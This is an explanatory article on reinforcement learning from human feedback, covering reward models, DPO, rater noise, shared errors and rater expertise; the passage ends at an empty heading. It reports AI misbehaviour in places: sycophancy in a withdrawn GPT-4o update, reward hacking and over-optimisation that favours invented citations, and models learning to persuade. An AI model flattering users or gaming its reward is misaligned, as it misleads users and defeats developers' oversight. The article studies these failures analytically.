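# When human feedback improves language models, and when it fails

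## What is human feedback, and how does it change a language model?

A language model, the kind of computer program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Human feedback is any judgement a person makes about a model's answers that a developer can use to change how the model answers later. It can be a paid worker's choice between two answers, a customer's thumbs-down, or a correction such as "no, wrong year" typed into a chat. The best-known way to use these judgements is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards the kind of answer people would probably prefer. OpenAI credited RLHF when it launched ChatGPT in 2022, and the large developers still use it, now alongside other methods.

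### Weights and the text of a chat

A language model stores what it has learned in its weights, a very large set of numbers it uses to predict the next word in a text. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* gives the example of completing the sentence "Instead of turning left, she turned ___". Early in training, the model's predictions are close to random. The training software then makes small changes to the weights, over millions of sentences, until likely words get high probabilities. "Right", "around" and "back" are all still possible, and the program chooses among them partly by chance, so the same question can get different answers.

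Chatting with the finished model doesn't change its weights. The software joins the developer's standing instructions, the user's messages and the model's earlier replies into one long text, called the context, with markers for who wrote what, and the model continues it. If a user objects that a treaty dates from 1848, not 1846, the objection becomes part of the context, and the next reply will probably take it into account. But the correction won't be in the context when someone else asks about the treaty, or when the same user asks in a new chat, so it won't affect those answers.

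Some products save notes from one chat and insert them into later ones, but a saved note is still text in the context. OpenAI's guide to consumer data lists memory controls separately from the settings for model improvement. Notes can still help a good deal. *Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) tested models that served simulated bank customers. After each failed attempt, the model received the correct sequence of actions and wrote a rule into an external store, which it could consult on its next try. Claude Sonnet 5's success rate rose from 24.8% to 39.7% without any change to its weights. The three researchers work for a company that sells such a memory system. Their test was also easier than most real use, because it repeated the same tasks and the corrections were always right.

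Notes also lose information when they are repeatedly summarised, as coding assistants do with their own context to save space. In the experiments of *Beyond Inference-Only Deployment* (2026), only 36.8% of the knowledge survived three rounds of summarising, compared with 80.4% when the researchers trained it into the weights. The same paper observes that assistants on the market overwhelmingly rely on context rather than updating the weights. Developers do update the weights, but centrally and for everyone at once, at intervals of weeks to months according to *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026). A correction typed today can change the model itself only if it enters the data for a later update, which at OpenAI requires that the user's settings allow it.

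### From raw text to an assistant

Training starts with pretraining, which is next-word prediction on an enormous body of text. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* describes datasets with trillions of tokens, which are words or parts of words. The result is a base model, which does little besides continue text. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) gives an example. When Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base was given the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was", it supplied George W. Bush's name and then continued with text about executive orders, plant breeders' rights and the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, a Llama model with further training, answered the same prompt in two sentences.

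Both models had learned the fact. Lambert thinks much of the later training, called post-training, draws out abilities the base model already has. He expects this to be true of light post-training, but less so where developers now use very large amounts of computing for it.

The first step of post-training is fine-tuning on example answers. The developer collects prompts with good answers and trains the model to predict those answers, using the same next-word method as before. OpenAI's InstructGPT (2022), which set the pattern for the field, used roughly 13,000 examples written by people, according to *From Tokens To Agents* (2026). Two years later, Tülu 3 used about a million, most of them written by other models. This kind of fine-tuning gives the model specific answers to imitate, but doesn't show it which of two decent answers is better or which answers to avoid.

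Preference comparisons supply that information. The model writes two answers to one prompt, and a person picks the better one. Developers ask for a choice because telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one, as Lambert explains in *Preference Data*, a chapter of the same textbook. Both answers may be wrong, in which case the "chosen" one is only the less wrong of the two. Some developers ask raters how strongly they prefer an answer, on a scale of five or eight points, but the usual training method uses only which answer they preferred.

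Reinforcement learning needs a score for every answer the model tries out, and people cannot read them all. So the developer trains a second model, the reward model, to stand in for them. It is usually a copy of the fine-tuned language model, altered so that it takes in a prompt and an answer and puts out a single number, r. The standard way to connect these numbers to people's choices is the Bradley–Terry formula:

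P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Suppose the reward model gives answer A a score of 2.0 and answer B a score of 0.5. The difference is 1.5, and σ(1.5) is about 0.82, so the formula predicts that people will pick A about 82% of the time. Scores of 12.0 and 10.5 would give the same 82%, because only the difference matters. Equal scores give 50%.

Training adjusts the reward model's weights to make the raters' choices as probable as possible. Each comparison has a loss, −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), which training reduces by changing the weights. If the rater in the example picked A, the loss is 0.20 and the weights change little. If the rater picked B, the loss is 1.70 and the update moves the two scores closer together. If enough other comparisons agree, B's score eventually rises above A's. The loss doesn't depend on whether the rater was right, so a mistaken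 choice affects the scores in the same way as a sound one.

Then comes the reinforcement learning itself. The model writes answers to a fresh set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm shifts the language model's weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. InstructGPT used 33,000 prompts to train its reward model and 31,000 in this last stage, where no person judged the answers being scored. The score is therefore a proxy, and a model can find answers that score well without being better, which researchers call reward hacking. To limit this, the usual objective subtracts a penalty:

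average reward − β × (distance from the starting model)

The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the new model's probabilities have moved from the old model's. A large β keeps the new model close to the old one, whose answers are similar to those the reward model was trained on, but it also limits how much training can raise the score.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), published in 2023, has the same objective but needs no separate reward model. For a given reward, the model that best balances reward against the penalty gives each answer a probability proportional to its old probability times e^(r/β). Solving for r shows that an answer's reward equals β times the logarithm of the ratio of its new probability to its old one, plus a term that is the same for every answer to that prompt. Bradley–Terry uses only the difference between two rewards, so the common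 term cancels. The developer can therefore replace r_A and r_B with β times each answer's log-ratio and train the language model directly on the comparisons, so that chosen answers gain probability relative to rejected ones. DPO uses the same human choices, including any mistakes in them. It is cheaper and easier to run, and Llama 3 and Tülu 3 both used it, though Lambert reports that reinforcement learning performs slightly better in controlled comparisons.

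Companies now combine many training signals. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes fine-tuning on ideal responses "written by humans or existing models", followed by reinforcement learning on several rewards at once. These rewards measure whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow OpenAI's written rules for its models, and whether users like them. Developers have to decide how much each reward counts, so other rewards can outweigh a human judgement used in training.

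### Who gives feedback, and in what form

Most of the preference comparisons used to train the best-known models come from raters, who are paid to judge answers by following detailed instructions, usually through a data company. Lambert describes a contract of about $500,000 as small, with data arriving in weekly batches over about six weeks and much of the early data being discarded. Their job requires raters to judge every item, even if they have no stake or expertise in the question.

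Users ask questions for their own purposes, so they can learn things about an answer that a rater could not. For example, a user who asked for a train connection may find that the answer sent them to the wrong platform. Explicit feedback is feedback that users give deliberately, by clicking thumbs-up or thumbs-down or by choosing between two answers shown side by side. A thumbs-up or thumbs-down applies to one answer and doesn't include a reason. Companies may train models on these clicks or use them only to compare versions of a model.

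Conversational feedback is anything a user types during a chat that bears on the quality of an answer, such as a correction, a complaint, a rephrased question, or thanks. It can show exactly what went wrong, which a thumbs-up or thumbs-down cannot. But the user wrote it to get a better reply, not to rate the answer, so somebody has to find it in the logs and interpret it. A rephrased question may mean that the answer was bad or that the user has thought of something else. *WildReward* (2026) is one recent attempt to train reward models on such everyday exchanges.

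### What counts as an improvement

Training a model on human ratings tends to raise its ratings, because training optimises for them. Judging whether feedback improved the model therefore requires another standard, such as whether its code runs, whether a specialist with time and sources confirms its claims, or whether people who took its advice are still glad of it a month later. Matters of taste are harder to judge because there may be no standard beyond what people like, but one can still check whether readers outside the original pool of raters agree.

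People can like a model's responses even when those responses are inaccurate or bad for them. In April 2025 OpenAI tested an update to its model GPT-4o on a small group of users, who seemed to like it, and then released it. Within days OpenAI began withdrawing the update because it flattered people, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger. A model's tendency to agree with or flatter people at the expense of accuracy or their interests is called sycophancy.

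*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) found something similar in feedback from users of Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. The researchers flagged conversations that risked distorting a user's beliefs, or in which the user handed over personal decisions and moral judgements to the model. These conversations had a higher rate of thumbs-up than the baseline. The researchers allow that some people may want to defer, so the result does not prove that those users were wrong about their own interests. Clicks are still useful feedback, because in OpenAI's experience a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong.

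### Human feedback beside newer methods

Since late 2024, a growing share of training has used verifiable rewards, which are scores that a program computes without any human judgement of the answer. If a model is asked for the sum of the primes below 20, a few lines of code can extract its final number, compare it with 77, and give a reward of 1 or 0. For a programming task, the check may be a set of tests that the model's code has to pass. OpenAI's o1 and the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 showed how much this method could improve models at mathematics and coding, and other developers followed. Fatigue and flattery don't affect the program's scores, but it can't judge whether an answer explains opportunity cost clearly to a beginner. The last stage of R1's training combined verifiable rewards with reward models for general preferences.

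AI feedback replaces the person in the comparison with an LLM judge, a language model that scores or compares answers. An early version was Anthropic's Constitutional AI, in which a model picks the answer that better fits a written principle. Price is a large part of the appeal. Lambert estimates that one human comparison costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars per prompt, while one from a strong model costs less than a cent. His rule of thumb is that human data has high noise and low bias, while AI data has low noise and high bias. "Low bias" needs some qualification, because his own chapter on preference data lists sycophancy and a taste for long answers and certain formatting among the things that human comparisons pass on to models. Many people make these errors in the same direction, so collecting more ratings does not average them away.

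The exact proportions of human and AI preference data in the newest models are not public, so it is hard to tell from outside how much human feedback developers still use. Sharma and colleagues, several of whom work at Anthropic, write that it "continues to play a central role" alongside synthetic data. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) describes most providers as heavily dependent on RLHF and adds that they disclose little about the process. Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*, see reliance on it growing because many realistic tasks have no dependable automatic check, though they are presenting an RLHF method of their own. It seems safe to say that developers now rely less on human judgement for tasks where a program can check the answer, but that it still matters a good deal for other tasks.

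### Four conditions

A tenant might ask a chatbot how much notice her lease requires and get a confidently worded wrong answer. Four things have to happen in sequence for her judgement of that answer to improve a later model.

1. She can judge. She knows the rule, or has the lease to hand and can understand the clause.
2. She looks. She reads the answer closely enough to notice the mistake.
3. She speaks up. She presses thumbs-down or types a correction, where she might have closed the window or quietly used the right figure.
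4. Her verdict reaches training. The company collects it, interprets it correctly and gives it enough weight to change the next model.

If any step fails, the correction is lost, but the damage depends on who is judging. A paid rater has to submit a choice even if he cannot judge the answer or has not read it, and in the data that choice looks the same as a careful one. The tenant, who doesn't have to respond, may even press thumbs-up if she misses the error, but most likely she does nothing, and the company has no record that the answer was wrong.

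## How much harm do wrong ratings do?

The harm from wrong ratings depends partly on how many there are, but more on whether raters tend to make the same mistakes. Random errors add noise to what the reward model learns, and a developer can compensate by collecting more ratings. When many raters err in the same direction, the reward model learns their error, and collecting more ratings only reinforces it.

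### Random errors

Suppose that 80% of careful raters would prefer answer A to answer B, so the true preference rate p is 0.8. Now suppose that slips flip a random share ε of the recorded choices. A recorded vote for A is then either a real vote for A that survived or a real vote for B that flipped:

observed rate = (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p) = ε + (1 − 2ε)p

Suppose clean ratings would favor one response over another 80% of the time. If a quarter of the choices are flipped at random, that rate falls to 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.65. A reward model fitted to these ratings with the Bradley–Terry formula learns a reward gap of ln(0.65/0.35) = 0.62, compared with ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39 from clean ratings.

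A still scores higher than B, because flips move the observed rate towards 50% but can't move it past 50% as long as ε is below one half. The preference does get weaker, though. Under the standard objective, ideal training multiplies the odds of A over B by e^(gap/β). With β = 1, that is a factor of 4 with clean ratings and 1.9 with the noisy ones.

Wrong ratings shrink large gaps by a larger proportion than small ones, so a developer can't correct for them all by lowering β. With a quarter of the choices flipped, even an answer that everyone prefers wins only 75% of its recorded comparisons, so no learned gap can exceed ln 3, or 1.10. If 99% of people prefer one answer to another, the gap between the two drops from 4.60 to 1.07. The reward model then has trouble distinguishing a slightly worse answer from a disastrous one.

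Wrong ratings increase the amount of data needed to detect a near-even preference. If 55% of people truly prefer A, about 400 correct ratings will put the expected result two standard errors above 50%. If 25% of ratings are flipped at random, the expected share for A falls to 52.5%, and the same confidence takes about 1,600 ratings. In general, the data needed grows roughly as 1/(1 − 2ε)², where ε is the fraction of ratings flipped, so it rises fourfold at ε = 0.25, 25-fold at 0.4 and 100-fold at 0.45.

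The formula also covers raters who sometimes guess. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) models a rater who judges some items carefully and flips a coin on the rest. A coin is right half the time, so a rater who guesses on half the items has an ε of 0.25. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) also describes a rater whose carelessness multiplies every reward gap by a number between 0 and 1. This rater makes mistakes mostly on close calls. With a multiplier of one half, the 99% pair falls to 91%, compared with 74.5% under random flips with an ε of 0.25.

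If a developer knows ε, the training loss can correct for it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the version for DPO:

corrected loss = [(1 − ε) × loss(label as recorded) − ε × loss(label reversed)] / (1 − 2ε)

When the corrected loss is averaged over correct and flipped labels, the terms for the wrong direction cancel, leaving the loss that clean labels would give. When each label has a 50% chance of being flipped (ε = 0.5), the denominator is zero and the labels contain no information to recover. The correction assumes that every pair is equally likely to be flipped, which is seldom true of human ratings.

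### Shared errors

The usual way to reduce random error is to ask several raters about each pair. If three raters judge independently and each is wrong 25% of the time, the majority is wrong only about 16% of the time. With five raters, that falls to about 10%.

Suppose one answer in a pair is correct and the other is wrong but fluent, and the fluent one has a 60% chance of fooling each rater. The majority of three raters is wrong about 65% of the time, the majority of five 68%, and the majority of 25 about 85%. In the flip formula, ε is above one half, so 1 − 2ε is negative. With one rater per comparison, the correct answer wins only 40% of the time, so the reward model learns a gap of −0.41 in favour of the wrong answer. Doubling the data makes the estimate of that gap more precise but doesn't correct the error.

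Such errors can have little effect on a dataset's overall error rate. If fluent wrong answers appear in 5% of the pairs, they add only three percentage points, but the reward model learns to prefer wrong answers on those pairs.

### Experiments that add errors on purpose

Researchers can measure the effect of errors by adding them to preference data and training a model on the result. In an early example, *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) treated a large reward model's scores as the truth. They flipped between 5% and 50% of the preferences based on those scores and used DPO to train a small model, with 770 million parameters (adjustable weights), on summarising and dialogue. They counted how often the reward model scored the trained model's answers higher than the starting model's.

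Each additional ten points of noise lowered the win rate by less than ten points when noise was below 30%, and by 20 to 30 points when it was above 40%. Training still helped at 45% noise but became harmful at 50%. This is roughly what one would expect if the harm from noise grows as 1/(1 − 2ε)². A stronger penalty for moving away from the starting model didn't generally help, but filtering out low-confidence pairs did for some kinds of noise.

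Later experiments found cases where wrong ratings did more harm. In *When Human Preferences Flip*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) made the chance of a flip depend on features of the answers, such as their length. On one dataset, HH_Golden, where the chosen answers are far better than the rejected ones, flipping 10% of the preferences cut the win rate of a DPO-trained Pythia-1B, a small open model, from 87% to 34%. On another, UltraFeedback, accuracy at predicting the clean preferences fell from 68% to 52% as flips rose to 40%, but the win rate only moved from 67% to 64%, with a dip in between. So the harm done by the same amount of noise can vary widely, depending on the data and on what the researchers measure.

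Xu and colleagues also trained a second, small model to estimate which labels had been flipped. When 40% of the labels were flipped, Llama-3.1-8B trained with these estimates won 68.5% of comparisons, against 56.1% with ordinary DPO. But the estimator used answer length, one of the kinds of feature that determined the simulated flips. Real raters' mistakes may depend on features that such an estimator leaves out.

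The closest test of the flip formula is Wu's *Aligning to Illusions* (2026). Wu swapped up to half the labels in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public set of about 160,000 comparisons of chatbot answers, and trained reward models of two sizes on the data. The average score gap between chosen and rejected answers halved when 16% of labels were swapped for the smaller model and 33% for the larger. The formula puts the halving point at 25% for near-even pairs, between the two results.

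Accuracy fell only slightly despite the damage. With 10%, 20% and 30% of labels swapped, the smaller model picked the original winner 0.9, 2.5 and 4.5 percentage points less often. Small drops are to be expected because random flips shrink gaps without reversing them, but a developer who checks only accuracy could miss a badly weakened reward model. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports similar robustness. When half the training labels were arbitrary, so that perhaps a quarter were wrong, average accuracy on RewardBench, a test for reward models, fell from 84% to 76%. With entirely random labels, it was 53%, close to chance.

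Wu then swapped 30% of the labels, choosing pairs by the size of their reward gap. Swapping the pairs with the widest gaps left most of the signal intact, while swapping the closest pairs nearly destroyed it. Gao, Alon and Metzler had found little difference between kinds of noise at the same overall rate, including a kind concentrated on close calls. One possible reason is that their noise made labels on close calls no worse than a coin toss, whereas Wu reversed every one of them, which is more like a shared error. Wu's result is worrying because people probably go wrong most often on close pairs.

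### How many real ratings are wrong?

Published estimates of the share of ratings that are wrong range from about 1% to nearly 50%, and much of the spread comes from the method. In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran a program called Cleanlab on five public datasets. Cleanlab flags labels that a trained classifier confidently contradicts. It flagged 1.4% of PKU-SafeRLHF, 3.6% of HelpSteer, 6.1% of UltraFeedback, 39% of HH-RLHF and 48% of SHP.

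The last two figures probably overstate the raters' mistakes. Pan and colleagues' method scores single answers, and their count for HH-RLHF, 321,600, is exactly twice the number of training pairs. The program therefore seems to have judged each answer alone, whereas the rater only compared it with another answer. A rater can correctly choose a poor answer over a worse one, and the "chosen" label would then look like an error.

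*RLTHF* (2025) took another route, training a reward model on all the human labels in a dataset and counting how many of them the finished model contradicted. For HH-RLHF alone, the available methods give these figures:

| Method | Result for HH-RLHF | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Cleanlab flags suspicious labels | 39% flagged | Pan and colleagues |
| Reward model contradicts the labels it learned from | 25% | *RLTHF* |
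| Anthropic's researchers disagree with its raters | about 37% | cited by Wu |
| 50 new participants disagree with the original labels | 44% | Wu |

Judges can disagree because they make mistakes or because their tastes differ, and the agreement rate alone cannot show which. If every pair had a clearly better answer and two judges erred independently, 63% agreement would mean that each was wrong about 25% of the time, since 0.755² + 0.245² is about 0.63. But two judges who never erred would also agree 63% of the time if 75.5% of people preferred one answer in each pair and the rest preferred the other. Wu estimates the underlying noise in HH-RLHF at 10–15%.

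There is some evidence that many of the suspect labels are mistakes. In *RLTHF*, a model trained by DPO with the contradicted labels reversed improved more from its starting point than one trained on the original labels. For *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025), people judged suspect HH-RLHF pairs again without seeing the original choice. The paper concluded that raters' biases towards long and sycophantic answers were "not uncommon", but ties had to be allowed because many pairs were of similar quality.

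There is no list of true answers to check data-cleaning methods against, so *Clean First, Align Later* (2025), a benchmark of these methods, judges each one by the model trained on the data it cleaned. From this evidence, an error rate of 10–30% for HH-RLHF seems plausible to me. If those errors were random, they would multiply the data needed by between 1.6 and 6. None of the overall rates shows how many errors are shared.

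### Why hard optimisation magnifies errors

A reward model's error about a rare kind of answer may look harmless on a test set, but optimisation makes that kind of answer common. Suppose that one in 100 of a language model's answers contains an invented citation, and that the reward model wrongly rates such answers above all others. If the language model writes 64 answers and the highest-rated one is chosen, a method called best-of-n, the chance that the chosen answer contains an invented citation rises from 1% to 47%. Reinforcement learning can raise it further by training the language model to produce such answers more often.

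Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this effect at OpenAI. (This is Leo Gao, not the Gao of the noise experiments.) A gold reward model labelled comparisons, smaller reward models learned from those labels, and the researchers then optimised against the smaller ones. The small models' scores kept climbing, while the gold score rose at first and later fell. For best-of-n, the curve was

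gold score = d(a − b × d)

where d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the starting model, and a and b depend on the reward model. The gold score peaks at d = a/(2b) and is back to its starting level at twice that distance. Reinforcement learning gave a similar curve with log d in place of the second d.

The labels in this experiment always matched the gold scores, so over-optimisation can happen without wrong ratings. A reward model trained on limited data makes mistakes of its own, and wrong ratings add to them. Training on more comparisons raised the gold score and reduced its later decline, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. The usual penalty on distance from the original model did no better than stopping training early, although Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their settings.

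Part of the effect comes from selecting answers that score highly by luck. If a reward score is the true quality plus independent noise, a very high score usually reflects both high quality and favourable noise. When quality and noise are normally distributed with equal variance, an answer that scores two points above average is on average only one point better. The score therefore overestimates the answer's quality, but true quality still rises with the score. For true quality to fall, optimisation must also find answers that the reward model badly overrates. Dropping the separate reward model doesn't solve the problem, since *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same rise and fall in DPO and related methods.

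How far can a developer safely push? Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, trained reward models on 600 to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter gold model. They found that the achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted divergence from the starting model. K should therefore grow only with the logarithm of M, as pushing further risks over-optimisation. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 multiplies the data by 500 but raises √log M only from 2.5 to 3.6.

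The same trend held, slightly less tightly, when random noise flipped 33.6% of the labels. The earlier arithmetic shows why. If noise makes 300,000 comparisons only as informative as 75,000 clean ones, log M falls only from 12.6 to 11.2. But the flips were independent and most likely to occur on close pairs, so we can't conclude that shared errors would do as little harm. Aouad and colleagues also used best-of-n and a mathematical approximation of reinforcement learning, and leave tests with human ratings and full training to future work.

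In the worst case in Wu's experiment, with half the labels swapped, choosing the best of up to 64 answers gave no real improvement. A developer would still have seen the corrupted reward model's scores rise as the number of answers grew, because the scores had come to track answer length.

Cleaning the data can help somewhat. Pan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with a reward model trained without suspect labels, and its rate of safe responses rose from 72.7% to 74.5% on one set of adversarial prompts and from 21.7% to 26.8% on another. Their filter flags labels that differ from those of similar answers, so it could miss a mistake that most raters share.

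### From a wrong answer to a used correction

User feedback can also fail by never reaching training. This example uses invented rates for the four conditions from the previous section. Out of 1,000 wrong answers, users could recognise the error in 600 (60%). They read 420 of those (70%) closely enough to notice it, and they report 210 (half). The company uses half of the reports, so 105 of the 1,000 errors, about one in ten, produce a correction that reaches training.

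The multiplication works because each percentage applies only to the cases that survived the step before. Studies usually measure the steps separately, on different people and different errors, and multiplying their averages can mislead. Suppose that half the wrong answers are obvious and half are subtle:

| | Obvious errors | Subtle errors | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| User can recognise the error | 90% | 30% | 60% |
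| User reads closely | 90% | 50% | 70% |
| User reports it | 75% | 25% | 50% |
| Company uses the report | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Corrections used, out of 500 each | 152 | 9 | |

The averages are the same as before, but the total is 161 rather than 105, and all but nine of the corrections concern obvious errors. Conversely, the people best able to judge may report the least, because an expert may spot a mistake at once and fix it without comment.

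A paid rater has to choose an answer, so he also labels the pairs where he doesn't spot the error. Suppose each of the 1,000 wrong answers is paired with a correct one, and the rater catches the same 420 wrong answers. If he guesses evenly on the other 580 pairs, he picks the wrong answer 290 times, an error rate of 29%. If fluency leads him to pick the wrong answer in 60% of those pairs, he makes 348 mistakes. The overall error rate rises only to 35%, but most of his labels on the 580 pairs he couldn't judge or didn't read closely now favour the wrong answer.

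## How much must a rater know to judge an answer?

A rater has to know, or be able to find out, whatever makes one answer better than the other. Most fluent readers know enough to compare two versions of a thank-you note. But when two answers explain a drug interaction, which one is better may depend on a single fact that only a pharmacist would question. Raters who can't check that fact still have to choose, so they go by what they can see, such as length, tone and layout. Experts judge better than lay raters on some tasks but not all, and there is less evidence than one might expect that expert ratings train better models.

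### When checking is easier than answering

Preference comparisons rely on answers being easier to check than to produce. Most people would need several minutes to find two whole numbers above 1 whose product is 8,051, but checking that 83 × 97 works takes one multiplication. Similarly, a reader can see that a summary leaves out the main event without being able to write a good one. A rater who finds a serious mistake in one answer can usually choose the other without confirming everything in it.

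An answer is harder to judge when the evidence isn't in the text. A rater can check a stated product of 83 and 97 by multiplying, but rereading a claim that a medicine is safe at 40 milligrams won't show whether it's true. The rater has to know the safe dose, or suspect that the figure needs checking and look it up.

Thinking for longer helps an AI judge follow an argument, but it can't supply a missing fact. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports scores on JudgeBench, a test that pairs a correct answer with an incorrect one. When OpenAI's o3-mini, a model from early 2025, reasoned at its high setting instead of its low one, its accuracy rose from 83% to 100% on coding and from 69% to 90% on reasoning problems, but only from 63% to 67.5% on questions of knowledge.

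Long code is also hard to judge, because a single faulty line can make a program wrong, so a rater must consider every line and how the lines interact before calling it right. The rater may run the program on a sample file, get the right output, and miss that it crashes on an empty file or lets strangers read the database.

Raters must judge some advice before its result is known. If a homeowner asks whether to fix her mortgage rate for five years, a financial adviser rating the answer can check the sums and notice if it ignores the fee for leaving early, but nobody can yet know which choice will cost less. The adviser can only judge whether the reasoning is sound given what is known now, which is a weaker test than the outcome.

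### What raters reward when they can't check

An answer's presentation is often a reasonable guide to whether it is correct. Suppose a rater can check 40% of pairs and picks the better-presented answer in the rest. If the better-presented answer is correct in 80% of the pairs he can't check, he chooses correctly 88% of the time overall. If presentation is unrelated to correctness, his accuracy drops to 70%. If the wrong answer is better presented in 70% of the pairs he can't check, it drops to 58%.

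The rater is equally careful and knowledgeable in all three cases, and only the answers differ. Rating weak early models was probably closer to the first case, because their wrong answers were often clumsily written too. Current models write fluently whether or not they are right, and training on ratings may even teach them to persuade (see the next section).

A confident tone can mislead raters. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo prompted models to answer more or less assertively, and found that crowd workers reported fewer factual errors when the tone was more assertive.

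Length and formatting also affect how reward models score answers. The RM-Bench test pairs a correct answer with one that contains a small error, and varies whether each is short, long or heavily formatted. Liu and colleagues report that Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B, a reward model that NVIDIA trained on human comparisons, picked the correct answer 92% of the time when that answer had the richer style, 77% when the styles matched, and 48%, slightly below chance, when the wrong answer had the richer style.

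Raters may account for only part of the 44-point gap. Style is easy to detect, so a reward model may rely on it more heavily than the raters did. But the model could learn that style predicts approval only if it often did in the training data they supplied.

Lay raters can also be too generous. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025), crowd workers gave higher average ratings than experts on 18 of 21 components of empathy. One explanation in the paper is that lay raters give the writer credit for good intentions, while trained raters look at what the message expresses. Lay raters seem to share this error, so hiring more of them would not fix it.

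### Experts and lay raters on the same answers

Expertise may hardly matter for judging everyday conversation. *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* (2023) had crowd workers and experts compare the same pairs of chatbot replies, with ties allowed. The two groups gave the same verdict 86% of the time and chose opposite winners 6.5% of the time. An LLM judge of that period matched the experts on 64.5% of comparisons.

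The result was much worse for summaries of articles. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) measured agreement between the median crowd rating and expert ratings using Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Alpha was 0.02 for coherence, 0.06 for relevance, −0.35 for consistency with the source and −0.39 for fluency. The crowd workers also failed to distinguish the four qualities. Gemma 3, an open model from Google, reached 0.65 on consistency, but both LLM judges in the study had negative alphas for fluency too.

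Alpha can be negative even if workers and experts would rank the summaries in the same order, because it falls when one group consistently uses a lower part of the scale. A negative alpha therefore doesn't show that the workers preferred what the experts disliked. Preference comparisons need only the order, so these figures may exaggerate how badly the same workers would do at choosing between two summaries.

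The most detailed recent comparison concerns emotional support. In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 answer about 3,000 Reddit posts by people venting or asking for advice. The model answered each post three times, once with no special instruction, once as a close friend and once as a licensed therapist. The researchers looked for answers that soothed the poster, reframed the situation, or endorsed the poster's view of what had happened and who was in the wrong.

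A group of 94 American adults marked which behaviours were present in 90 of these answers, with about three people per answer. Two clinically trained raters independently marked 60 of the 90. The table compares the majority verdict of the lay raters with the verdicts on which both experts agreed. The last column gives κ, another measure of agreement, where 0 is again chance and 1 is perfect.

| Behaviour | Lay majority marked it when both experts did | Lay majority left it unmarked when both experts did | Agreement between the two experts (κ) |
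|---|---|---|---|
| Soothing | 86% | 59% | 0.80 |
| Reframing | 67% | 80% | 0.69 |
| Endorsing | 60% | 86% | 0.40 |

Lay raters missed two in five cases of endorsement, although they had instructions to look for it. That figure is based on only 30 cases, and the 95% confidence interval for the share they caught is 42% to 75%. The experts also had trouble with endorsement. The average lay score agreed with the average expert score (κ = 0.41) about as well as one expert agreed with the other. Averaging removes some noise, so this doesn't show that lay raters are as good as experts, but part of the gap between them may exist because endorsement is hard for anyone to judge.

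The overall ratings matter more for RLHF, because developers usually ask raters which answer is better, not whether it endorses the writer's explanation of events. Answers written as a friend endorsed that explanation 13 percentage points more often than answers written as a therapist. Lay raters still scored the two 2.87 and 2.78 out of 4 for helpfulness, well within the half-point margin that the researchers had set in advance for calling them equal. Training a reward model on those scores would do almost nothing to discourage endorsement. It is less clear whether training should discourage it, since some writers really have been wronged, and Chi and colleagues did not measure how anyone felt or behaved afterwards.

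Lay raters may also have no preference where experts do. In *Exploring LLMs for Automated Generation and Adaptation of Questionnaires* (2025), a majority of 13 experts favoured one set of AI-written survey questions over another for all three questions in a study of political trust. The 238 ordinary participants split fairly evenly. With so few experts, a handful of people could have produced the majority. If the experts were right, the lay choices would still do less harm than the inflated empathy ratings, because an even split has almost no effect on which answer a reward model favours.

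### Credentials and instructions

A rater who claims expertise may not have it. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) asked people whether "they" in a sentence meant one person or several. Among native English speakers recruited online, those who declared expertise in English got 68.5% right, and those who declared none got 69.0%. Local students who had training in the subject and spoke English as a second language got 80.8%.

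The paper attributes the difference to the recruitment site, which never made clear that "expertise" meant knowledge of linguistics. Inattention among the online workers could also account for some of the difference. Either way, a developer would have gained nothing by paying extra for the self-declared experts.

Even experts need clear instructions. For *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025), a test of reward models that handle images, the data company Surge AI supplied specialists at $250 an hour. Three of them judged whether each answer was correct. All three agreed on 61% of answers at first, and on 75% after the researchers improved the instructions, for instance by telling raters to focus on major errors.

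If each specialist erred independently and equally often, those figures would mean that the individual error rate fell from about 15% to 9%. By the formula in the previous section, a 15% error rate roughly doubles the data needed to detect a close preference, while a 9% rate raises it by about half. Rewriting a page of guidelines costs far less than hiring twice as many specialists.

### Do expert ratings train better models?

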